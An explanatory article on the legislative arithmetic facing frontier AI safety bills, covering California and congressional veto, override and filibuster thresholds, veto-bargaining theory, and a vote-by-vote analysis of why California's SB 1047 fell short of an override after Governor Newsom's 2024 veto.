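# Vetoes, overrides and the filibuster: how many votes frontier AI safety bills need

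## Frontier AI safety bills and the votes that can stop them

Frontier AI safety bills aim to make catastrophes involving the most capable general-purpose AI models less likely by placing duties on frontier developers, the companies that train those models. Each bill sets its own definition of a frontier developer, based on computing power, cost or revenue. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted such laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). US federal law does not regulate the development of frontier models (Third Way, *What Are Frontier AI Models*).

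A frontier AI safety bill can have the support of most legislators and still fail, because American lawmaking has many veto players, meaning people or bodies whose agreement is needed to change the law. Each chamber of a legislature is a veto player, and so is a governor or president, unless the legislature has enough votes to override the veto. In practice, some committee chairs and a large enough minority of US senators are veto players too. If any of them refuses to agree, the law stays as it is.

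### What the bills require

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, compares six state bills with European rules, a set of international pledges by AI companies and a proposal from the developer Anthropic, covering the period up to June 2026. All of them call for the developer to write a safety plan, publish it (often with redactions), assess whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and take steps to reduce the dangers it finds. Most of the bills also require incident reports to the authorities, in several cases within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. The harms covered are very large, with thresholds such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

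The bills agree less beyond that core. Illinois requires outside audits, while lawmakers in California and New York each drafted a version of that requirement but removed it before the law was final. California's SB 1047 included a duty to be able to shut a model down completely, the "kill switch", but none of the newer bills from California, New York, Illinois or Michigan does. Developer liability was another of SB 1047's most disputed provisions, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the later bills in California, New York and Michigan also departed from SB 1047 on liability.

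The main proposals, as CSIS describes them:

- SB 1047 (California, 2024) would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and at least $100 million of computing to train, with duties for developers, operators of computing clusters and auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.
- SB 53 (California, 2025), by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener, requires published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections from developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom signed it in September 2025.
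- New York's RAISE Act, short for Responsible AI Safety and Education, imposes similar publication duties and a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025.
- A ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws came before Congress in 2025, inside a large budget bill, and Congress dropped it.
- The White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 call for a light national law with preemption, meaning that federal law would displace state law.

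CSIS notes that the heaviest approaches have failed and the moderate ones have become law, but this pattern doesn't necessarily reflect what legislators wanted. Majorities in both houses of California's legislature voted for SB 1047, and the governor vetoed it.

### Through the California legislature

California has 40 senators and 80 Assembly members. A bill begins in its author's house and, if it passes there, goes through the same stages in the other. According to a California Energy Commission guide, the Rules Committee of each house assigns the bill to a policy committee, which hears testimony and votes. The Senate's president pro tempore and the Assembly's speaker influence this process from the start by making the committee appointments, and the chairs come from the majority party. To leave a committee, the bill needs a majority of that committee's full membership.

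A bill that would cost the state money must then pass the Appropriations Committee, where many bills die. Each house's committee puts bills above a cost threshold on a "suspense file" and decides them all at one hearing. The thresholds are low, at $50,000 in the Senate and $150,000 in the Assembly, according to the news outlet CalMatters (2026). A safety bill that requires a state agency to collect and read reports could easily exceed them. Lawmakers settle the outcomes in secret beforehand and read them out rapidly at the public hearing. In May 2026 the Senate's committee stopped 90 of 332 bills this way, and the Assembly's stopped 169 of 637. The official purpose is to save money, but CalMatters describes the hearing as also a chance to kill controversial bills quietly and please powerful interests. The committee can also amend a bill without its author's consent to reduce its cost, according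 to the California State Association of Counties' *Legislative Update*.

AI bills get no exemption. The results in the Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* list two that the committee held: SB 833, on AI in critical infrastructure, and SB 1106, on AI agents. Bills held that day were effectively dead for the 2025–26 session, as the counties' association RCRC explained in *Senate and Assembly Appropriations Committees Act on Nearly 700 Bills* (2026). A third, SB 813 on AI standards, passed with amendments, but the committee sent it back to the Rules Committee, one more place where it could stop. (The same list has an unrelated SB 1047, whose subject is a neurodegenerative disease registry. California reuses its bill numbers, so anyone looking up the AI bill needs the 2023–24 session.)

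A bill must be public in its final form for 72 hours before a floor vote, and it passes only if a majority of the house's full membership votes yes. The second house then repeats the process. If it changes the text, the bill returns to the first house for a concurrence vote, in which that house accepts or rejects the changes. If it rejects them, the bill goes to a conference committee of three senators and three Assembly members, and both houses must approve the committee's version. Under the text in Justia's *California Constitution, Article IV, Section 10*, neither house may pass ordinary bills after August 31 in even-numbered years, so a delay late in the summer can stop a bill even if neither house votes it down.

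The governor can then sign the bill, veto it, or do nothing. In California, a bill he doesn't return ordinarily becomes law after 12 days, or after September 30 for bills passed at the end of a two-year session. A vetoed bill goes back to the house where it began. The legislature can override the veto with a vote of two-thirds of the members in each house. Chris Micheli, a Sacramento lobbyist, explains in *Considering vetoed bills in California* (2025) that neither house has to take up a veto, and that the legislature's own rules give it 60 days to do so, not counting joint recesses.

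### Through Congress

The federal process follows the same outline but has more points where a bill can stall. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, describes the stages in *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). After a member introduces a bill, it goes to a committee, whose chair chooses which of the many waiting bills to consider. The chair's power lies mostly in declining to take bills up. If the chair does take one up, the committee debates and amends it in a session called a markup, then sends it on by majority vote.

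In the House of Representatives, the majority party's leaders largely decide which bills reach the floor, usually by one of two routes. The first, "suspension of the rules", allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments, and the bill needs two-thirds of those voting to pass. In the second, the Rules Committee, where the majority party holds nine seats to the minority's four, writes terms of debate for that bill. If the House approves those terms, a simple majority can pass the bill. If the leaders choose neither route, support from rank-and-file members does little to advance the bill.

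The Senate gives its majority much less control. It can take up a bill quickly and without a recorded vote by unanimous consent, but a single senator's objection prevents this. A senator who warns the leader in advance of an objection has placed a "hold" on the bill. Without unanimous consent, the process starts with a motion to proceed to the bill, and senators can debate that motion without limit. Opponents can therefore filibuster, blocking the bill by refusing to let debate end.

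Cloture is the vote that ends debate. Sixteen senators sign a motion, and the Senate votes on it two session days later. For most legislation, cloture needs the votes of 60 of the 100 senators. The Senate may then spend up to 30 more hours on the bill before a final vote, which needs only a simple majority. Opponents can make supporters repeat this process, because most bills face at least two possible filibusters, one on the motion to proceed and one on the bill itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*.

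Both chambers must agree to identical text, either by trading amendments or through a conference committee, before a bill goes to the president. The president then has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto it. If he does neither, the bill becomes law if Congress is in session and dies if Congress has adjourned for good (a pocket veto). After an ordinary veto, the chamber where the bill began votes first on an override. If that vote fails, the other chamber does not vote (Congressional Research Service, *Veto Override Procedure in the House and Senate*, 2015). The bill also dies if either chamber declines to hold a vote.

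### The thresholds

Several of these votes require a supermajority, which is a share larger than one half. The number of votes needed is the required share of legislators, rounded up to a whole number. The last column shows how many legislators it takes to defeat the bill.

| Vote | Rule | Arithmetic | Yes votes needed | Enough to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Senate, pass | More than half of all members | 40 ÷ 2 = 20 | 21 | 20 not voting yes |
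| California Assembly, pass | More than half of all members | 80 ÷ 2 = 40 | 41 | 40 not voting yes |
| California Senate, override | Two-thirds of all members | 40 × ⅔ = 26.7 | 27 | 14 not voting yes |
| California Assembly, override | Two-thirds of all members | 80 × ⅔ = 53.3 | 54 | 27 not voting yes |
| US House, pass | More than half of those voting | 435 ÷ 2 = 217.5 | 218 at full attendance | 218 voting no |
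| US Senate, cloture | Three-fifths of all senators | 100 × ⅗ = 60 | 60 | 41 not voting yes |
| US Senate, pass | More than half of those voting | 100 ÷ 2 = 50 | 51 at full attendance | 50 voting no |
| US House, override | Two-thirds of those voting | 435 × ⅔ = 290 | 290 at full attendance | 146 voting no |
| US Senate, override | Two-thirds of those voting | 100 × ⅔ = 66.7 | 67 at full attendance | 34 voting no |

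The vice president breaks ties in the US Senate, so 50 votes can be enough to pass a bill there. In California, an "urgency" bill, which takes effect immediately, needs 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly to pass. Opponents can block an override in either chamber. Fourteen California senators can sustain a governor's veto even if all 80 Assembly members want the bill, and 34 US senators can do the same for a president's veto.

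### All members, or only those voting

Overriding a veto in California requires two-thirds of all members of each house, while in Congress it requires two-thirds of the members voting in each house, provided a quorum is present. The two rules are equivalent when every member votes yes or no. Absences can lower the number of votes needed in Congress, but not in California.

An override in California needs two-thirds of all members in each house, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. In Congress it needs only two-thirds of those voting. California's Senate has 40 members, so an override there takes 27 votes. If five senators do not vote, 27 is 77 percent of the 35 who do, and Congress's rule would require only 24. If 14 do not vote, the override fails even if all 26 remaining senators support it, whereas 18 would be enough under Congress's rule.

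California records a member who votes neither yes nor no as "no vote recorded", whether the member is absent or present, and CalMatters (2024) reported that the effect is the same as a no. Figures from CalMatters' vote database, published by LAist, show that the average Democratic lawmaker cast fewer than nine no votes in a year, out of about 2,200 opportunities, and missed close to 100 votes on bills. Some of those missed votes were genuine absences, but withholding a vote, known in the Capitol as "laying off" a bill, is also a common way to oppose a colleague without saying so. In Congress, by contrast, voting no does more to sustain a veto than staying away.

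Congress counts the two-thirds needed for an override among members present and voting. The Constitution does not specify this; the reading comes from congressional procedure and tradition, according to the Congressional Research Service (1998). State rules vary. An older table in *Inside the Legislative Process* lists Connecticut and Florida as also requiring two-thirds of those present, while California counts all members elected. Alabama and Arkansas also count all members elected but require only a majority, so their governors' vetoes are much weaker.

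Cloture differs from other votes in Congress because it requires three-fifths of all sitting senators, however many vote. A senator who skips a cloture vote therefore helps the filibuster as much as one who votes no. An override requires two-thirds of those voting, so with 100 senators voting it takes 67 votes, while cloture takes 60. With 90 voting, both take 60, and with 80 voting, an override takes only 54.

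## How to work out the coalition a bill needs

A threshold such as 27 of 40 gives the size of the coalition a bill needs, but not who has to be in it or how strict the bill can get before they stop supporting it. Political scientists have a fairly standard way of working this out. They developed it mostly for the US president's veto, but it also applies to governors' vetoes with small changes.

1. List the veto players, and note any that the others can bypass.
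2. Rank the members of each chamber from most to least favourable to the bill.
3. Count down each ranking to the number of votes required. The legislator at that place is the pivotal member.
4. Ask whether each pivotal member, and the governor or president, prefers the bill to the status quo.

A bill can become law with the governor's signature or through an override, if everyone needed for one of those routes prefers it.

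### Veto players and pivotal members

George Tsebelis set out the idea of a veto player in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) to compare how easily countries can change their policies. Some veto players are institutions, such as presidents and legislative chambers, and others are parties, such as the members of a governing coalition. Policy change gets harder as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences diverge, because there are fewer alternatives to the status quo that all of them would accept.

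Tsebelis treats a chamber as a single veto player, but anyone trying to pass or stop a bill has to persuade particular legislators. Krehbiel argued in *Pivotal Politics* (1998) that the vote that matters is usually the one that lets supporters override a veto or end a filibuster, rather than the one that completes a simple majority. If California's 40 senators are ranked from most to least supportive of a bill, the 21st decides whether it passes and the 27th decides whether an override succeeds. If the 27th supports the bill, the 26 above presumably do too, and the override doesn't need the 13 below. An override needs both chambers, so it depends on whichever of the two override pivots, the 27th senator or the 54th Assembly member, likes the bill less.

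Krehbiel showed in *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock* (1996) that supermajority rules produce gridlock even when one party controls both the legislature and the executive, because the pivotal members are still there and may belong to the majority party. His theory also explains why laws that do pass tend to pass by wide margins. Cameron and Gibson (2020) report in *New Directions in Veto Bargaining* that supermajorities enacted almost every important federal law after the Second World War.

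### A worked example

In a simple model, the strictness of a state's AI safety law is a point on a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 is the status quo. Each politician has an ideal point on the scale and prefers whichever of two options is nearer to it. The legislature offers the governor a bill, and the governor can accept or refuse it but not amend it. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty 2004) traces this model to work by Romer and Rosenthal in 1978 and uses it as the base for most later models.

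Someone whose ideal is above the status quo will accept a bill up to the point where it overshoots the ideal by as much as the status quo falls short. With the ideal written as *i* and the status quo as *q*, that limit is 2*i* − *q*. Suppose that:

- The governor's ideal is 2, so the governor signs anything up to 4.
- The override pivot's ideal is 3.5, so that member accepts anything up to 7.
- The median legislator, whose vote decides ordinary passage, has an ideal of 6.

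If the legislature is willing to override vetoes, it can pass a bill at 6. The governor prefers the status quo, which is 2 points from the governor's ideal, to the bill, which is 4 points away. But the override pivot is 2.5 points from the bill and 3.5 from the status quo, so that member votes to override and the bill becomes law. Cameron and McCarty assume that an executive who foresees an override signs the bill to avoid embarrassment. If the legislature never overrides, the strictest bill that can become law is at 4, the governor's limit.

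By the same arithmetic, a member votes yes if their ideal is above the halfway point between the status quo and the bill. With the status quo at 0, the halfway point is 3 for a bill at 6, and weakening the bill to 4 lowers the halfway point to 2. The change wins over every member with an ideal between 2 and 3, as well as the governor.

It also shows how easily an override can fail. With a bill at 6, the override pivot gains only 1 point over the status quo (3.5 minus 2.5). If that member expects even a modest penalty for defying the governor, such as losing support for their own bills, the override fails. The same member would gain 2 points from a bill at 5 and 3 points from a bill at 4. Legislators who want to beat a veto therefore have a reason to pass a bill less strict than the override pivot's stated limit.

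The table changes one number at a time.

| Case | Governor signs up to | Override pivot accepts up to | Law if overrides are used | Law if they never are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 4 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Override pivot's ideal is 2.5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Override pivot's ideal is 1.5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Governor's ideal is 3 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Status quo falls to −2 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
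| Status quo is already 2 | Nothing stricter | 5 | 5 | 2 (no change) |

When the override pivot's ideal point is 1.5, the governor is easier to satisfy than two-thirds of the legislature, so the power to override does not allow any more bills to pass.

The fifth case could represent the aftermath of a serious AI incident. The law would be the same, but politicians would think worse of leaving it alone, which has the same effect as moving the status quo down the scale. If the status quo falls by 2 points, the governor's limit rises from 4 to 6, and the legislature gets the bill it wants without any change in anyone's ideal. An incident might well change ideals too, and that would have a larger effect per point, since each point added to the governor's ideal raises the limit by 2.

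The last case matters for anyone deciding whether to settle for a weak bill. Once the law is at 2, this governor has exactly the law they want and will veto anything stricter. More generally, if overrides never happen, any law between the governor's ideal of 2 and the median's ideal of 6 can't be changed, because the governor will block a stricter one and the legislature won't pass a weaker one. Cameron and Gibson call this range the gridlock region. If overrides are available, it shrinks to between 3.5 and 6. So a modest first law can make a stronger second one harder to pass, unless experience with the first law changes people's minds.

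### Why vetoes happen at all

In the example so far, the governor never vetoes a bill, because the legislature knows what the governor will sign and sends either that or a bill that can survive a veto. This is why Cameron and McCarty warn that an executive who rarely vetoes may still be shaping every bill, so a count of vetoes is a poor measure of the veto's power. Bills can also die before they reach the executive. Brady and Volden's *Revolving Gridlock* describes how, shortly before George H. W. Bush became president, conservative senators filibustered a minimum wage increase until the Democratic leadership dropped it, and the House shelved its own version.

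In *Veto Bargaining* (2000), Charles Cameron argues that vetoes happen because legislators are unsure what the executive will accept. Suppose California's legislators think the governor's ideal is either 2 or 1, and they cannot override a veto. A governor at 2 would sign bills up to 4, but a governor at 1 would sign only bills up to 2. The median legislator, at 6, can choose a bill at 2, which either governor would sign, or risk a veto with a bill at 4.

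The safe bill leaves the median legislator 4 points from their ideal. The stricter bill leaves them 2 points away if the governor signs it and 6 points away if the governor vetoes it. If π is the probability that the governor is the tougher type, the stricter bill's expected distance is 2(1 − π) + 6π, or 2 + 4π, which is less than 4 when π is below one-half. So if the legislators think π is 40 percent, they send the stricter bill, and 40 percent of the time they get a veto.

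Vetoes become more likely as the two sides move further apart. If the median legislator's ideal were 3, the best gamble would be a bill at 3, worth taking only if π were below one-third. A legislature that wants only a little more than the safe bill has less reason to risk ending up with no bill.

A veto threat can reduce the uncertainty, though not remove it. In a model by Steven Matthews that Cameron and McCarty review, the executive makes a speech before the legislature settles on a bill. An executive who would happily sign the legislature's favourite bill can say so and be believed. All other executives make the same threat, including some who are bluffing and would sign that bill. Legislators then concede more than they would without the threat, but they still can't tell exactly how much they need to concede.

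An executive can also have a reason to veto a bill they prefer to the status quo if the legislature may pass another one. In an example from Cameron and McCarty, put on the 0 to 10 scale, the legislature wants 10 and the governor's ideal is either 2.5 or 6. Only the governor at 6 would accept a bill at 10, but both would accept a bill at 5. The governor at 6 likes a bill at 5 even more than one at 10, so they may veto the stricter bill in the hope of getting the milder one. They sign the stricter bill only if the chance that no second bill ever comes is at least 60 percent. When that chance is exactly 60 percent, opening with the strict bill is worthwhile for the legislature as long as the chance of facing the governor at 2.5 is no more than about 63 percent.

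Several of Cameron's predictions follow from this haggling. The legislature should make concessions when it passes a vetoed bill again. Important bills should draw more vetoes than minor ones, because their supporters are more likely to bring them back. The concessions on important bills should also be smaller. Vetoes of important bills should become rarer at the end of a session, when an executive gains nothing by holding out for another offer. The veto of SB 1047 in 2024 and the signing of SB 53 a year later fit the general pattern of a veto followed by a bill the governor would sign. Some executives invite the second bill. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, quote a veto message in which the president promises to sign the bill if Congress fixes the problems he lists.

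### Vetoes that legislators want

Uncertainty can't explain every veto. In 2015 the Republican Congress passed a bill approving the Keystone oil pipeline, although President Obama had left almost no doubt that he would veto it and an override had little chance. Nolan McCarty pointed out in *Where do vetoes come from* (The Monkey Cage, 2015) that passing the bill did very little to get a pipeline built. It made more sense as an attempt to blame the president.

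McCarty had developed the idea with Tim Groseclose in *The politics of blame* (2001). In their model, Congress and the president each know exactly what the other wants, but voters are unsure where the president stands. Congress passes a bill that voters would like but the president would not. The veto then shows voters that the president's views are further from theirs than they had thought. Congress gains an election issue but gives up a compromise that both it and the president would have preferred to the status quo.

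This tactic makes sense only if voters are uncertain about the president, since a veto that reveals nothing new does no damage. It works best against a president whom the public believes to be moderate. Congress also has to care less about the policy than the president does, or it would accept the compromise. Cameron and McCarty expect such vetoes to be more common in election years, and they note that the conflict of interest behind them is most plausible when different parties control Congress and the presidency.

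Democrats in Congress sent the Family and Medical Leave Act to President George H. W. Bush shortly before the 1992 election, knowing that he opposed it and that they lacked the votes to override a veto. They campaigned on the veto, won the presidency and enacted family leave in 1993.

Members who expect a veto can vote for a bill to please their voters without having to live with the result. This matters for vote counting because some of them might hesitate if their vote would actually make the bill law. Cameron and Gibson add a second motive, which they call virtue signalling. Legislators also want to prove their commitment to their own activists and donors. That would explain why House Republicans voted dozens of times to repeal all or part of Obama's health care law while he was still in office to veto it, when one vote might have been enough to embarrass the other side.

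### How well the theory fits the record

John Gilmour's *Sequential Veto Bargaining and Blame Game Politics as Explanations of Presidential Vetoes* tests the two explanations against each other, using bills that presidents vetoed in six Congresses between 1987 and 2000, all with divided government. For each bill, Gilmour read what newspapers and *Congressional Quarterly* had written when it cleared Congress. If reporters were already sure of a veto, uncertainty about the president couldn't be the cause, and if they were unsure, Congress couldn't have been deliberately provoking one.

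Leaving out minor bills, Gilmour counted 78 vetoes. Reporters had called 30 of them certain, and presidents had openly threatened another 17. Only 13 were uncertain. The rest were surprises or involved bills that had passed with two-thirds majorities. To test these forecasts, Gilmour also examined 86 important bills that became law in the same years. Reporters had not expected a veto of any of them, and only one had passed under a veto threat, so presidents rarely bluffed.

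This is a problem for Cameron's theory, but it doesn't show that most vetoes are about blame. Gilmour counted 28 vetoes, a little over a third of the total, as likely blame cases by his own judgement. Cameron had found only five clear cases between 1945 and 1992, using a much stricter test that required a prominent veto, a coming presidential election and a hopeless override attempt. We can't infer much from either count about governors who share a party with the legislature, because Gilmour studied only divided government.

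More recent votes in Congress suggest that posturing has grown. If legislators passed bills only to make law, they would attempt an override only when it had a chance, and failed attempts would be close. Cameron and Gibson examined the 167 vetoes between 1975 and 2018 and found that 60 percent of failed override attempts in the House, and 45 percent in the Senate, fell short by more than a tenth of the votes required. The number of cloture votes that failed by a similarly wide margin rose from about 10 per Congress before 1995 to more than 23 afterwards. Cameron and Gibson still think the classic models explain which bills become law, but the models don't explain much of the voting on bills that fail.

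Other studies test whether the veto changes policy, which matters more for working out a coalition. Kiewiet and McCubbins, whose work Cameron and McCarty review, found that the veto helps presidents who want to cut spending much more than presidents who want to raise it. The same asymmetry should apply to AI bills, because a governor can use a veto to keep a law weaker but not to make it stricter. McCarty and Poole estimated a general version of the bargaining model and found strong evidence for its basic structure, but they rejected several of its predictions. They suspected that presidents also influence which bills come up and that Congress often lacks full information.

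The best evidence on governors comes from differences between states. *Veto Override Requirements and Executive Success* (McGrath, Rogowski and Ryan, 2018) compares governors' budget requests with what legislatures enacted in fiscal years 1987 to 2011. It finds that governors far from their legislature's position were more likely to get their way where an override needed a larger share of votes. This matches the prediction from the worked example, where a higher threshold makes the override pivot harder to win over. Budgets are convenient for testing this because both sides' positions are in dollars, whereas positions on a safety bill have no common unit.

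Party distance between governor and legislature is an imperfect guide to state vetoes. Klarner and Karch, in *Why Do Governors Issue Vetoes*, studied 48 states from 1971 to 2002 and found that vetoes depended more on governors' formal powers, the party make-up of the legislature and the election calendar than on the individual governor. But in the 2025–26 sessions, according to the state policy firm MultiState, the two states with the highest veto rates were Colorado and California, where Democrats held both chambers and the governorship. Six of the top ten were under one-party control. That is unsurprising, since roughly three-quarters of all states were, but it shows that a shared party does not guarantee a signature.

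### Party leaders and the agenda

Everything above assumes that a bill gets a vote. Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins think this assumption leaves out the most important part of the process. In *Setting the Agenda*, they argue that the majority party works like a cartel whose leaders control which bills reach the floor. Leaders use that control to stop bills their own members dislike and avoid votes that would split the party. A bill could then have the support of every pivotal member and still never reach the floor. California's suspense file gives leaders this kind of power.

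Researchers often test the idea by looking for "rolls", votes in which a bill passes although most of the majority party opposes it. If leaders control the agenda, rolls should almost never happen. Shor and Kistner found that rolls are common in many state legislatures. In Texas, where Republicans have held both chambers for more than two decades, about 1 in 20 floor votes passed something that most Republicans opposed. State leaders therefore control the agenda less completely than the theory suggests, and their control varies a lot between legislatures.

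Roll rates have a weakness as evidence, since leaders might avoid rolls simply because most members agree with them. Cox, McCubbins and Thad Kousser addressed this by studying two state cases in which the agenda rules changed while the membership stayed much the same. The rule changes affected how often parties lost, though not massively, according to a summary on adambrown.info, *Party Power or Preferences*.

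Someone counting votes can combine the two theories more easily than choose between them. A leader or committee chair who can keep a bill off the floor belongs on the list of veto players in step 1, with their own ideal point. If the Assembly speaker's ideal point in the worked example were 2.5, the speaker would prefer the status quo to any law stricter than 5. The bill at 6 would then never get a vote, even though two-thirds of the legislature would have voted to override a veto.

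### What a single scale leaves out

Real bills have many parts, and a governor might accept demanding audits but refuse even mild liability. The legislature could then drop liability, tighten the audit rules and end up with a bill that both it and the governor prefer to the original. People who rank members on a single scale of strictness will miss trades like this, because on that scale dropping liability looks like weakening the bill.

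Cameron and McCarty think most of the simpler predictions still hold with several policy dimensions, as long as the legislature acts as one person. But a legislature has many members, and the ranking in step 2 may change from one provision to the next. For example, a member with a data centre in their district may be a safe yes on a bill that only requires reports, but become the pivotal vote if the bill adds liability, even if they don't mind liability themselves. It is safer to redo the ranking after every major amendment.

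The ideal points are also guesses. For Congress, researchers estimate them from thousands of recorded votes, but few legislators have voted on more than a handful of AI safety bills. Public statements, requests for amendments and earlier veto messages help, though politicians can use any of these to bargain. Placing the status quo is hard too. A governor who expects Congress to act soon may see less harm in leaving state law as it is than one who expects Congress to do nothing.

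Finally, people sometimes refuse an offer they resent, even when accepting it would leave them better off. In laboratory "ultimatum games", one person proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Players often reject small shares. Cameron and McCarty caution that these games differ from veto bargaining and that almost nobody had run experiments on vetoes. Still, a bill set exactly at the governor's limit gives the governor almost nothing over the status quo, so even slight irritation with its sponsors could lead to a veto.

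## Counting SB 1047's votes against the override threshold

SB 1047 passed both houses of California's legislature with votes to spare, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. An override required 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. The bill received 30 votes in its last Senate vote, three more than an override required, and 48 in the Assembly, six too few. The legislature never voted on an override, so those two roll calls are the best evidence of how close an override was.

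### What the final bill required

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and modified versions that cost more than $10 million to fine-tune (adapt with further training), according to The Verge. Before training a model, a developer had to be able to shut it down completely and put a written safety and security protocol into effect, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). The developer could not release the model, or use it for much beyond training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Fortune (2024) gave mass casualties and property damage above $500 million as examples.

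The bill also required developers to send the state attorney general a statement of compliance, report safety incidents and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The attorney general would be able to read the unredacted protocol and audit reports, and to sue. Companies that run large computing clusters would have to assess whether a customer planned to train a covered model. The bill protected whistleblowers and created a Board of Frontier Models. A state agency would update the definition of a covered model every year from 2027, with the board's approval.

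Amendments in August had already softened the text. An earlier version set up a state office, the Frontier Model Division, and made developers certify their compliance to it under penalty of perjury. The amendments removed both the office and the perjury clause. They also narrowed the ban on releasing a model when there is an unreasonable risk that it "can" cause critical harm, by changing "can" to "will". One amendment made the bill stricter by moving the first audits forward from 2028 to 2026.

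### The three floor votes

The totals below come from the action history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) adds the number of senators who did not vote in May.

| Floor vote in 2024 | Yes | No | No vote recorded | Needed to pass | Needed to override | Yes votes against override threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
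| Senate passage, May 21 | 32 | 1 | 7 | 21 | 27 | 5 above |
| Assembly passage, August 28 | 48 | 16 | 15 | 41 | 54 | 6 below |
| Senate concurrence, August 29 | 30 | 9 | 1 | 21 | 27 | 3 above |

Fortune reported the Assembly vote as 41–9 on the day, and Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* repeated that figure after the veto. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) lists every name and gives the official count as 48–16. Reporters probably took the count when SB 1047 reached the 41 votes it needed to pass. Assembly members can add their votes later in the day if the result stays the same, and it seems seven more then voted yes and seven more voted no. The journal notes members who switched their votes on other bills that day, but none on SB 1047. The difference matters for an override count because 41 votes would have been 13 short.

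In the Senate, the yes votes fell by only two between May and August, but the noes rose from one to nine. Most of the new noes probably came from senators who had not voted in May. The two Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee also did not vote when it approved the bill 5–0 on May 16, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024).

Not voting has the same effect as voting no, so the rise in open opposition hurt the bill less than it might appear. Democrats held 31 of the 40 Senate seats by then, so they could have overridden the veto without any Republicans, as long as no more than four Democrats voted no or didn't vote.

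### Six votes short in the Assembly

The Assembly's journal lists names without parties. Matching the names to parties gives this division:

| | Yes | No | No vote recorded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 46 | 7 | 9 | 62 |
| Republicans | 2 | 9 | 6 | 17 |
| All members | 48 | 16 | 15 | 79 |

One of the 80 seats was vacant, which did not lower the override requirement. Speaker Robert Rivas voted yes, as did two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron. The Democrats who voted no were Jasmeet Bains, Jacqui Irwin, Evan Low, Kevin McCarty, Cottie Petrie-Norris, Luz Rivas and Avelino Valencia.

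Nine Democrats had no vote recorded, and they are the obvious place to look for six more votes. Two of them, Sabrina Cervantes and Liz Ortega, were on sick leave. The other seven all voted on the bills immediately before and after SB 1047, each of which passed 77–0. One of the seven, Stephanie Nguyen, was presiding when SB 1047 came up, but she voted on other bills while presiding later that afternoon.

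So these seven members were probably "laying off" the bill. A campaign for an override would have had to change their minds, or those of members who had openly voted no. How many it needed depends on who stayed:

- If all 48 supporters held and both absent Democrats joined them, the bill needed four more votes.
- If the two Republicans dropped out, it needed eight of the 16 Democrats who had not voted yes.
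- If five Democratic supporters dropped out as well, it needed 13 of those 16.

Supporters would likely have lost some votes in an override. When the Assembly voted in August, Newsom might still have signed the bill, so a Democrat could support it without opposing him. A Democrat who voted to override would have openly defied a governor of the same party, who could sign or veto that member's own bills for two more years. Supporters would therefore probably have needed at least six more votes.

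### Who pressed the governor

The legislature sent the bill to Newsom on September 9, and he had until the end of the month to decide. Several of the largest AI developers opposed it, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. OpenAI argued in an August letter to Senator Wiener, the bill's author, that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. The California Chamber of Commerce urged a veto. After Newsom vetoed the bill, the chamber's president, Jennifer Barrera, thanked him and said it would have stifled innovation and put California's place as the global hub of AI at risk (CalChamber, 2024).

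Some of the pressure on Newsom came from fellow Democrats in Congress. Eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, wrote to him in mid-August asking him to veto the bill if it reached him. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill well-intentioned but ill informed. About two weeks after the letter, 46 of the 62 Assembly Democrats still voted yes. But many people expected Newsom to run for president, which gave him more reason than most state legislators to care what Democrats in Congress thought.

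On the other side, Anthropic asked for changes to the bill in July. After the August amendments, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it did not fully endorse the bill. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported it. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies asked Newsom to sign the bill, including some from companies that opposed it.

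Supporters also cited opinion polls. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, said that the vast majority of Californians backed it. According to the press release that quoted him, on the California State Senate's website, tech workers were even more likely to support it than the general public. Polls like these are sensitive to how the question describes the bill, because few respondents have read it. They also gave supporters limited leverage, because Newsom was in his last term as governor.

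### Newsom's objections and the replies

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected first that the bill selected models by the cost and amount of computing used to train them. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous, so a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a false sense of security.

The bill partly addressed this objection, since a state agency would have revised the definition of a covered model every year. The objection is also hard to reconcile with the industry's. Taken literally, it is an argument for a law that covers more developers, which the Chamber of Commerce was not asking for. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, also concentrated on the largest developers.

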